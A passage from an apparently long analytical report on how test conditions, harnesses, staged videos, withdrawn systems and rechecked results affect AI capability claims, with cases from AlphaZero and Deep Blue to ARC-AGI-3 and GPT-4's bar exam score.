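Later in 2019, DeepMind tested AlphaStar under tighter conditions, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). The program used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, a limit set in consultation with Wünsch. It played anonymously on the public European ladder and used all three of the game's factions, up from one in the earlier matches. The final versions won 61 of 90 games and reached Grandmaster, the top league,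 with each faction, which placed them above 99.8 percent of ranked players.

AlphaStar did not need the whole-map view or extreme bursts of speed to beat nearly everyone on the ladder, though it lost 29 games there, compared with none in its 10–0 record against professionals. The two records do not show how much the restrictions weakened AlphaStar, because the opponents were different and DeepMind had also changed the training. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) argues more broadly that milestones of this kind reveal little about an approach's strengths and weaknesses, because extensive tests are too expensive and there is usually no comparable system. The ladder games did not solve that problem, but they answered a specific objection to the January matches.

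### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Conditions matter just as much when both players are machines. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten the leading chess program Stockfish. In 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. DeepMind ran the match and chose the settings for both sides.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Chess.com that the score was not particularly meaningful. Both programs had one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not use its code for spending more time on some positions than others. The version was also a year old, ran more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested, and had too little memory to store the positions it had examined. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

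DeepMind published the results of a larger match a year later, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Each program now had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, up from one, and its settings were based on those of a leading computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, drew 839 and lost six.

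AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64 percent to 57 percent, cutting its lead from about 100 Elo points to about 52. Luck is unlikely to explain the drop, since the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 68 to 134 points for the first match and 44 to 60 for the second. These intervals assume independent games, though, and repeated openings would make both too narrow. Romstad was right that the original settings had inflated AlphaZero's lead, and the share of draws did rise, from 72 to 84 percent. But the settings were not the only reason AlphaZero won, since it still led in the second match and also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

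The hardware remained unequal, and it is hard to say which program benefited. AlphaZero ran on DeepMind's specialised chips, which could do far more arithmetic than Stockfish's ordinary processors, but it examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million or so. Each program had the kind of hardware it was designed for, and matching them on any single measure of computing power would not have made them equal. DeepMind could vary the thinking time, however, and Chess.com reported that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time.

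### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

For language models, much of the argument about conditions concerns the harness, meaning the software, prompts and tools used to run a model in a test. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of small puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people new to the game, and a model scores 100 percent if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

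In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The model writes private reasoning before each move, but with the standard harness it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part.

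OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every move. When OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

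OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings open to every customer. He acknowledged that this created "a potential parity issue" between companies, but thought it acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost. OpenAI's 38.3 percent is hard to compare with the official 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5 because both the harness and the games differed. OpenAI's score came from the public games, while Opus 5's came from a set that ARC Prize mostly keeps private.

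ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. Its most detailed comparison is for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the scores at six levels of reasoning effort were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
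| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences in the right-hand column mean little, but the gap between the columns is far too large to be luck. Effort also affected scores a great deal with the standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter, probably because a model that loses its reasoning has to keep redoing it. At maximum effort, the adapter cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

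The standard score measures how well a model learns an unfamiliar game through the same minimal interface as its competitors, including how well it selects what to write down. The adapter score measures how well the model learns with the memory features its developer provides, which is closer to what customers get.

Both scores came from harnesses, including the 62.7 percent that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats as the corrective to the higher score. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a test that takes this memory away from a model is not a neutral comparison with people. The adapter score is also flawed because it combines the model's ability with its developer's work on memory, which other developers may have done better or worse.

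The choice of harness can even reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz's post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score for each entry, GPT-6.2 leads by 100 to 97.7. The same list gives GPT-5.6 its standard-harness score of 7.78 percent. Someone comparing the two OpenAI entries would see a gain of 92 points in four months, but the gain on the standard harness was about 62.

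A harness designed around the games can raise scores further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They reported a score of 95.35 percent on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol. They reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better score, so some of the gain comes from second tries.

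Scores on public games cannot show whether such a harness would work on games its designers had never seen. The Decoder reported that in an earlier test with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a known game with a hand-built harness, and zero on an unfamiliar one.

### Staged and edited videos

In all of these cases the system really did what the audience saw. A staged or edited video can show something that never happened.

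In December 2023, Google published a video of a person drawing, moving objects and making hand gestures while its new model, Gemini, seemed to watch and reply aloud. Google told Bloomberg that it had given Gemini typed prompts and still images from the footage. The video's description mentioned only that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the replies. In one scene, the person silently makes the hand shapes for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini appears to recognise the game. Google's blog post about the video shows that Gemini received photographs of all three shapes at once, with a hint that this was a game.

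Gemini identified the game from the photographs, so it could do this at least once with still images and a hint. The test gave no evidence that Gemini could follow live video. Google added live conversation through a phone's camera to its Gemini app in 2025, so the video was a fair forecast, but viewers in 2023 had no way to know that.

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving through streets and on a highway to the company's headquarters. The opening text said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "the car is driving itself". Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about the video in 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to Reuters, which reported the testimony in January 2023, the car had followed a predetermined route using a three-dimensional map that customers' cars did not have. Drivers had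 taken control during test runs, and a car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the aim of the video was to portray "what was possible to build into the system".

If the final drive went as shown, it supports the claim that a prototype could complete one specially mapped route after several attempts. Tesla's figures for that year suggest how reliable its prototypes were. The company told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that drivers had taken over from the self-driving system 182 times in 550 miles, or about once every three miles.

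### Testing the upper limit of ability

Developers sometimes use favourable conditions to find out the most a system can do, which is reasonable, and Elluswamy's explanation resembles this defence. Canaan and colleagues note that acting very often, or using more information than a person could process, may look unfair in a game but be extremely useful elsewhere. They cite Haomiao Huang's argument that it was good for AlphaStar to exploit its precise control because the research was meant to help with complex real problems.

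People who test models for dangerous abilities have an even better reason to help the models succeed, since a poor harness could make a dangerous model look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3, 38.3 or about 95 percent on the same public games, depending on the harness. Anyone who had taken the first score as its limit would have badly underestimated it. The risk of underestimating a model is also one reason researchers run open-world evaluations, in which a model attempts long real-world tasks once or a few times and researchers judge the results by reading the logs closely. Even the best score so far is only a minimum for what the model can do, because a better harness may raise it.

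The defence justifies giving one's own system every advantage, but not handicapping the opponent. DeepMind could fairly run AlphaZero on the chips that suited it best. But to claim that AlphaZero was better than Stockfish, DeepMind also had to let Stockfish play at full strength, and in 2017 it did not. Customers also cannot tell from an upper limit what to expect unless they will have the same conditions. Tesla mapped the route for its 2016 demonstration in advance, but its buyers would also drive elsewhere.

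## What is lost when the winning system is withdrawn

When one of Stockfish's developers objected to the settings of its match with AlphaZero, both programs still existed, and DeepMind ran a larger match with better settings. Garry Kasparov also objected to the match he lost to Deep Blue in May 1997. Some of his objections were reasonable and some were not. A third match could have tested most of them, but IBM declined to play one and withdrew the machine from chess.

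### Six games in New York

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996, after losing the first game. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer, the developer of Chinook, and Aske Plaat, another computer scientist, report that Kasparov studied the program's play during the match, found weaknesses and used them to win three of the last five games. They also followed the 1997 rematch in New York.

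IBM's team prepared for the rematch in secret, rebuilt the chess chips and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full time on testing and chess knowledge. A smaller machine called Deep Blue Junior toured the country playing exhibition games. The team could study Kasparov's whole career, but he had no games by the new Deep Blue to study. He therefore prepared for a typical chess program, planning to avoid early fights, manoeuvre slowly and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes.

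This worked in the first game, which Kasparov won. But the rules allowed IBM's team to change the program between games, so he could not assume that it would have the same faults in the next one. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, described one fault in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). Just before the match, the team had raised the program's scores for king safety so far that they hit a ceiling, so in the first game the program could not distinguish a very bad position from an extremely bad one.

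In the second game Kasparov chose a closed position, a type thought to suit humans, and Deep Blue outplayed him. On move 37 it played a quiet bishop move instead of a queen move that would have given Kasparov counterplay. Kasparov resigned eight moves later. Chess players on the internet soon found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, repeatedly checking the opponent's king so that it can never escape. His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. Schaeffer and Plaat treat the final position as a draw, while the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls it "possibly drawn".

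After the third game, Kasparov suggested that a person might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. He could not see how a machine that found the bishop move could have missed the draw. Schaeffer and Plaat thought this was easy to explain. Deep Blue usually took about three minutes a move, but it spent about 15 on the bishop move because its search kept finding problems with the queen move it had initially ranked highest. The search was deep enough to find the consequences of the bishop move, but the draw by perpetual check was a few moves beyond its reach.

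Kasparov asked for printouts of Deep Blue's calculations. He had still not received all of them when he wrote about the match for *Time* later that month, though IBM eventually published the logs. Murray Campbell, who worked on Deep Blue's evaluation of positions, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that modern programs could reproduce practically every move it made, sometimes almost immediately. Campbell was one of the people Kasparov had accused, but anyone with a chess program can test his claim without the logs. Reproducing the moves does not prove that nobody intervened, but it removes Kasparov's main reason for suspecting that someone did.

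The next three games were draws, although Kasparov had winning chances in the fourth and fifth. In the sixth, he allowed a well-known knight sacrifice on move 7 and resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later said it was a deliberate gamble, because he knew the sacrifice was strong but expected that a machine would not give up a piece without a concrete gain.

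Kasparov's bet would have been a good one against other programs. According to Hsu, an international master later tried the same position against the commercial programs of the day and beat them all, because they took back a pawn and gave up the attack. But Hsu's team had examined the position about two months before the match and found that Deep Blue already rated the attack as worth more than the lost piece. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who helped the team, said in a 2009 interview with *New in Chess* that they had also told the program to play the sacrifice on the morning of the game. Kasparov lost the deciding game partly because he understood chess programs well in general but had very little information about this one.

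IBM was Kasparov's opponent, and it also sponsored and organised the match. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' integrity, but they noted that IBM paid everyone who was supposed to be impartial. They added that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote that the loss was his own fault and that he had accepted the conditions.

Schaeffer and Plaat asked whether the match showed that Deep Blue was better than the best human players, and answered, "No, at least not yet." They gave two reasons:

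- They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to convert his chances. This is the weaker reason, because converting chances is part of playing well.
- IBM had paid for a match with the champion, so Deep Blue had not had to qualify by beating other leading players. They thought it might have struggled against the positional style of Anatoly Karpov, for example. One opponent is poor evidence for a claim about all of the best players, and even for that opponent, six games left a very wide confidence interval.

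They did think Deep Blue had shown it could compete with Kasparov, and they congratulated its team on winning the "holy grail of computer chess".

### The rematch that nobody played

Kasparov proposed a third match that would have met most of these objections, with ten games over 20 days and an independent organiser. He wanted to see the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent, with his representative present, and he offered to play for a winner-take-all prize.

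IBM refused a rematch in September 1997. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on." Another spokesperson told Reuters that the scientists wanted to work on other grand challenges, according to *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*, a page on the history of the world championship. Kasparov replied that IBM was acting like an investor who takes his profits and runs. Raymond Keene, the grandmaster who wrote *Blue funk*, had bet champagne that IBM would withdraw, and he thought many chess players would find the decision cynical.

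IBM's stated reason is plausible. Hsu and Campbell had worked on chess computers since the 1980s, and companies do not usually keep a research team on a problem they consider solved. IBM also had little to gain from a rematch. It estimated that the 1997 match, which had a prize fund of $1.1 million, had brought it $500 million of free publicity. Another win would have been worth less, and a loss would have undone some of that benefit. Whatever IBM's motive, its refusal limited the evidence to six games.

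By 2000, Kasparov's side had also turned down a chance to play again, as IBM had. Hsu left IBM in 1999, paid for the rights to the chess chip and tried to arrange a match himself. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000) summarises an open letter in which Hsu said that, after a long exchange of emails, Kasparov's agent replied that "Gary does not want to be involved in any way." This is only Hsu's account, and Kasparov may have disliked the terms.

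### Was Deep Blue dismantled?

A common claim is that IBM dismantled Deep Blue straight after the match. Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* repeats it and adds that the Computer History Museum acquired one of the machine's two racks in 1997. IBM's *Deep Blue* omits the intervening years and says only that the machine "was retired to the Smithsonian" after the victory.

Better evidence contradicts this version. Keene wrote in October 1997 that IBM had assigned Deep Blue to analysing financial and medical data. CIOL's *IBM Deep Blue shifted to museum*, a Reuters report from 2002, states that the machine did database research at IBM's Watson Research Center for four years and that IBM retired it in 2001. IBM then gave one tower to the Smithsonian. *Deep Blue*, the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for the other tower, has the number L2004.8, which suggests that the tower arrived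 in 2004, not 1997.

IBM stopped Deep Blue from playing chess in 1997 and took it out of service about four years later. For much of that time, a rematch was probably technically possible. By 2002, an IBM scientist told Reuters that running the machine was no longer really feasible.

### How later matches settled the question

Over the next nine years, matches between other programs and top players settled the question Deep Blue had left open. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, played two of them. Kasparov played two while he was still the top-rated player, and Michael Adams, one of the ten highest-rated players in the world, also played.

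| Match | Human points | Machine points | Human wins | Draws | Machine wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramnik v. Deep Fritz, 2002 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Kasparov v. Deep Junior, 2003 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Kasparov v. X3D Fritz, 2003 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Adams v. Hydra, 2005 | ½ | 5½ | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Kramnik v. Deep Fritz, 2006 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In 2002 and 2003, the two best human players scored half the points in 18 games against computers. The 95 percent interval for that result runs from 35 to 65 percent, so the computers may have been somewhat weaker or stronger than their opponents. People could still compete with computers, so concluding otherwise from the 1997 match was wrong, or at least premature.

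Hydra's win over Adams is much harder to attribute to luck. If two equal players drew half their games, a given player would score at least 5½ out of 6 about once in 315 matches. Adams was not the champion, however. Kramnik's loss in 2006 is weaker evidence on its own. Under the same assumption, an equal opponent would beat him by at least 4–2 about one time in five, and he lost one game by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. But these results agreed with each other, and chess programs kept improving every year. In later public matches, grandmasters usually received a handicap, such as an extra pawn.

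The conditions had improved too. Kramnik received a copy of Deep Fritz before each of his matches, and in 2006 the rules allowed only limited updates to its opening moves during the match. Kasparov had wanted something similar from IBM. The 2006 result is more convincing because Kramnik could look for weaknesses in advance and still did not win a game.

None of this establishes how strong Deep Blue was. In 2005 Campbell suspected that the best commercial programs had become as good as Deep Blue. Programs from two or three years earlier had drawn with Kasparov and Kramnik, so if Campbell was right, Deep Blue was probably at least close to Kasparov's level. But this relies on one developer's impression of a machine that had not played for eight years.

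### What people can learn from a system they can still test

Kasparov was once able to test a position on a version of Deep Blue after a match. According to Hsu, he visited IBM's laboratory after the 1996 match to find out whether he should have sacrificed a bishop for a pawn in one of the games. Playing the position out against the machine showed him something he could not have learned from a published record of the game. The machine found replies he had not considered at the board, and he was glad he had not tried the sacrifice.

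In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, 3–0, and DeepMind then retired it from competition. DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and later that year it described a stronger version in enough detail for others to build similar programs. But AlphaGo had lost one of its five games to Lee Sedol in 2016, after he made a move it handled badly. Outsiders could analyse that game, but they could not try the same idea on the program again.

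KataGo is one of the programs that followed. David Wu released it in 2019, and anyone can download the code, the finished neural networks and earlier versions from throughout its training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used this access to search for weaknesses. They trained an opponent in three steps:

1. The opponent, which began with no knowledge of Go, played an early and weak version of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
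2. When choosing a move, the opponent looked ahead by using KataGo's own network to predict the replies. For this, the researchers needed to run KataGo on any position they liked, but did not need to see the numbers inside the network.
3. Whenever the opponent won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more deeply.

The first opponent the researchers trained got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This opponent won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it could not lose this way and repeated the training, and the new opponent exploited a different weakness. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo apparently did not detect the danger until it was too late.

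This opponent won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It played Go badly enough that even amateurs could beat it. People could also learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without computer help during play.

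These results refute the claim that KataGo is robust, which thousands of ordinary wins had seemed to support, though it is still much better than people at ordinary games of Go. The method also worked on other strong Go programs that the opponent had never trained against. Wang and colleagues cite a separate project that beat a private copy of AlphaZero in 65 percent of games when the copy searched 800 times per move. AlphaGo may well have had a similar weakness, but only DeepMind could test for it.

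Continued access also let people test the repairs. KataGo's developers added positions from these attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new opponents against the result, and against two defences of their own:

- The new opponents won 91 percent of games against the version of KataGo that had trained on the added positions.
- Nine rounds of alternately training attackers and defenders produced a version that a fresh attacker still beat in 81 percent of games.
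- A program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, lost 78 percent of its games.

The defences worked better against the attacks they had trained on than against new ones, most of which were variations on the same ring. A developer who had tested only the original attack could easily have announced that the problem was fixed.

### OpenAI Five's open matches

A developer can provide some of this access without releasing a system. OpenAI Five was a program that played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. A few days later OpenAI let the public play against it over a long weekend. OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of its 7,257 competitive games. It lost the other 42, to 29 teams.

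The loss rate against these players was therefore between about 0.4 and 0.8 percent, a far tighter estimate than any two-game match could give. Most of the teams were much weaker than OG, the world champions, so this range does not estimate how often OG would have won. The open matches also still allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, so they gave no evidence about the full game.

The 42 losses may be the more useful result, because they show that determined players could sometimes beat a program that had just beaten the champions. Some teams did so more than once. But the public could play OpenAI Five for only a few days, and could not run it on chosen positions or train an opponent against it. That access was enough to measure its win rate, but probably not to find the kind of weakness researchers found in KataGo.

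### The two versions of o3

Companies now run most leading AI models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. A company can change or withdraw one of these models at any time, and the model it sells may not be the one it announced.

OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, and released a model of that name on April 16, 2025. ARC Prize tested both on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The December version scored 75.7 percent when it produced six answers for each puzzle and 87.5 percent when it produced 1,024. The April version scored 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium. At high effort, it left too many puzzles unanswered for ARC Prize to give a reliable score.

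The models differed as well as the settings. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 used less computing power than the December version at every setting, and that OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. The December version had also trained on 75 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, while the released one had trained on none. The rules allowed this training, but it may have contributed to the higher score. Without access to the December version, nobody outside OpenAI could measure how much each difference mattered.

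The same thing happened with FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25 percent of them, when no other model had passed 2 percent. Epoch tested the released model in April and got about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch. OpenAI's December chart had shown a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 without the most compute-intensive settings.

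OpenAI's announced scores were therefore not false, and ARC Prize had run the December puzzle test itself. The scores are evidence that OpenAI had a model in December that could achieve them when run at great expense, but they were a poor guide to what customers would be able to use in April.

The scores were still good forecasts, and someone who dismissed the December announcement because the April model fell short of it would have badly misjudged later progress. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 90.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at under $12 a puzzle, compared with an estimated $4,500 for the most expensive o3 test. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz quoted. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which is harder than the problems in the original o3 test, GPT-6 Astra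 scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

### Retired models and preserved weights

Even when a company releases exactly the model it announced, researchers may not be able to test it for long. In March 2023, OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing computer code that many published papers had used. Researchers protested that nobody would be able to reproduce those results, and OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available through a programme for researchers. Retirement also makes it harder to compare old and new models. A researcher who invents a better test can run it only on models that are still available, and a rating system can't directly compare new models with those that have been withdrawn.

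Some companies have begun to address this. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, along with models it uses heavily within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model again without them. One reason for the commitment was that researchers still have much to learn from older models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. Anthropic has since kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying customers.

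Preserving a retired model's weights is worthwhile because deletion is permanent, and a company that keeps them can still decide to grant access later. But Anthropic's general commitment gives outside researchers no right to use a retired model, so the company decides who may test it and on what terms. To repeat an old result, researchers would also need the same harness and settings, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. And a promise to keep released models does not clearly cover a version that a company shows once and never releases, as OpenAI did with the December o3.

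Publishing the weights, as Wu did with KataGo's, solves more of the problem, since nobody can take back copies that other people have downloaded. But this also means a developer cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, and competitors can use it for free. A developer unwilling to accept those drawbacks can still do more than Kasparov asked of IBM in 1997, by keeping the exact version behind a public claim running for a fixed period and letting outside researchers choose the tests.

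## What happened when headline results were checked

The two FrontierMath scores for o3 could both be right, but other checks have found problems with the evidence itself. Four results illustrate different problems of this kind, and all of them spread widely before outsiders checked them.

| Claim | Announced | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reaches the 90th percentile on the bar exam | March 2023 | Wrong comparison group |
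| Google's program lays out chips at least as well as people do | June 2021 | Data and code not fully available |
| An AI tool raises materials discovery by 44 percent | November 2024 | Data that could not be trusted |
| GPT-5 solves ten open Erdős problems | October 2025 | Mislabelled achievement |

A result may still be real even if it was compared or labelled wrongly, and anyone with the right reference material can correct the mistake. Missing code makes it hard to tell whether there is a result at all, and nothing calculated from untrustworthy data counts as evidence.

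### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Most American states license lawyers using the Uniform Bar Exam, which combines multiple-choice questions, essays and practical writing tasks and is scored out of 400. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 298, at about the 90th percentile, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 a score of 213, at about the 10th. According to the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito reported a score of 297 and also put it close to the 90th percentile.

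A percentile is a rank within a group, so it depends on who is in the group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, traced the 90th-percentile figure to February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score well below test-takers in general. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree from Harvard, estimated where GPT-4's score would fall in other groups:

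| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 69th percentile | 48th percentile |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd percentile | 42nd percentile |
| People who passed | 48th percentile | 15th percentile |

About 31 percent of people who took the bar exam in July did better than GPT-4, three times the share that OpenAI's figure implied. Compared with only those who passed, GPT-4 was about average overall and weak on the written part, which is closer to a lawyer's work than multiple-choice questions are.

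According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a legal education course that first-time test-takers seemed the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the aim was to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Either choice is defensible, but the February group is much harder to justify because readers who see "test-takers" will not expect so many of them to have already failed.

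Much of the original result survived. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice section again and confirmed its score of about 76 percent. He questioned how the original researchers had graded the written answers, but if their total of 297 is right, GPT-4 passed by the standard of every jurisdiction that uses the exam (Tech Brew, 2024). Neither passing nor the 85-point gain over GPT-3.5 depends on which human test-takers GPT-4 is compared with.

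The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) still repeats the old figure without mentioning the problem with the comparison group. It also raises the concern that people take the exam without notes, while a model may have memorised relevant legal texts, or even the questions, in training. Katz and his colleagues reported that GPT-4 had not seen the questions, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this without the training data.

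### Google's chip-placement program

Designing a computer chip includes deciding where to put its largest blocks, called macros, many of which hold memory. Poor placement lengthens the wires and can make the chip slower or less efficient. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their program could produce a layout in under six hours that was "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

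The program used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It placed the macros one at a time, received a score for the finished layout based on wire length, density and congestion, and adjusted its choices to score better on later layouts. Google reported that the program also beat simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also keeps some that make the layout worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

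According to Communications of the ACM, the authors promised in the paper to supply the code "upon reasonable request". In January 2022 Google released software called Circuit Training, which it said reproduced the method. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) reported in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that they had to reverse-engineer two essential parts hidden in the release, including the calculation of the score. In a later version of their paper, they wrote that neither the data nor the code was fully available as of November 2025.

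Two early studies disagreed with Google's results. The first, done inside Google in 2022, concluded that simulated annealing worked better when properly implemented. Cheng and colleagues presented the second at a conference in 2023. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) cross-checked both and concluded that Google's method was slower and performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. Markov is an experienced chip-design researcher, but he was not a neutral judge. According to Google's researchers, he had co-written the internal study and did not disclose this.

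In September 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note warning that the paper's performance claims had "been called into question", as AIwire's *Google’s Controversial AI Chip Paper Under Scrutiny Again* (2023) reports. The next day, *Nature* retracted a favourable commentary by Andrew Kahng, who had reviewed the paper for the journal and later joined the attempt to reproduce it. The retraction notice said that he had changed his assessment, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

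A year later the journal removed the editor's note. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Google says the investigation had ended in April 2024 and "found entirely in our favor", while Markov says nobody has addressed the major concerns. The article also covers Markov's claim that Google rebuffed internal allegations of fraud before publishing the paper. Google calls the allegations baseless and says the employee who made them admitted having no evidence.

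*Nature* also published an addendum by Google's researchers. According to *AlphaChip (controversy)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, they disclosed in it that the original work had used starting coordinates from commercial design software. Some of the credit for a good layout might therefore belong to that software. The addendum included a test meant to show that the coordinates were not responsible for the results. A reader commenting on an article by the journalist Mark Halper objected that the test used a single example that was not in the original paper.

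Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, gave Google's defence. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini led the original work. They and Jeff Dean argued that Cheng and colleagues had not run the published method, and Cheng's team repeated its tests with changes that answered each objection:

- Goldie and colleagues objected that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chips first. Cheng's team therefore started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, and also tried pre-training its own. It pointed out that Google's documentation from 2022 described results without pre-training as comparable to or better than those in the paper.
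- They objected that the critics had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, and half as many graphics processors. Cheng's team raised the number of collecting processes from 26 to 256, compared with Google's 512. It kept eight graphics processors, which Google's own documents recommended, and matched the amount of data that Google's program processed in each training step.
- They objected that training had stopped too early. Cheng's team doubled its length and allowed up to two more attempts on large designs when training failed to settle.
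- They objected that the test chips used outdated manufacturing technology. Cheng's team added modern ones, including a design that Google had published.

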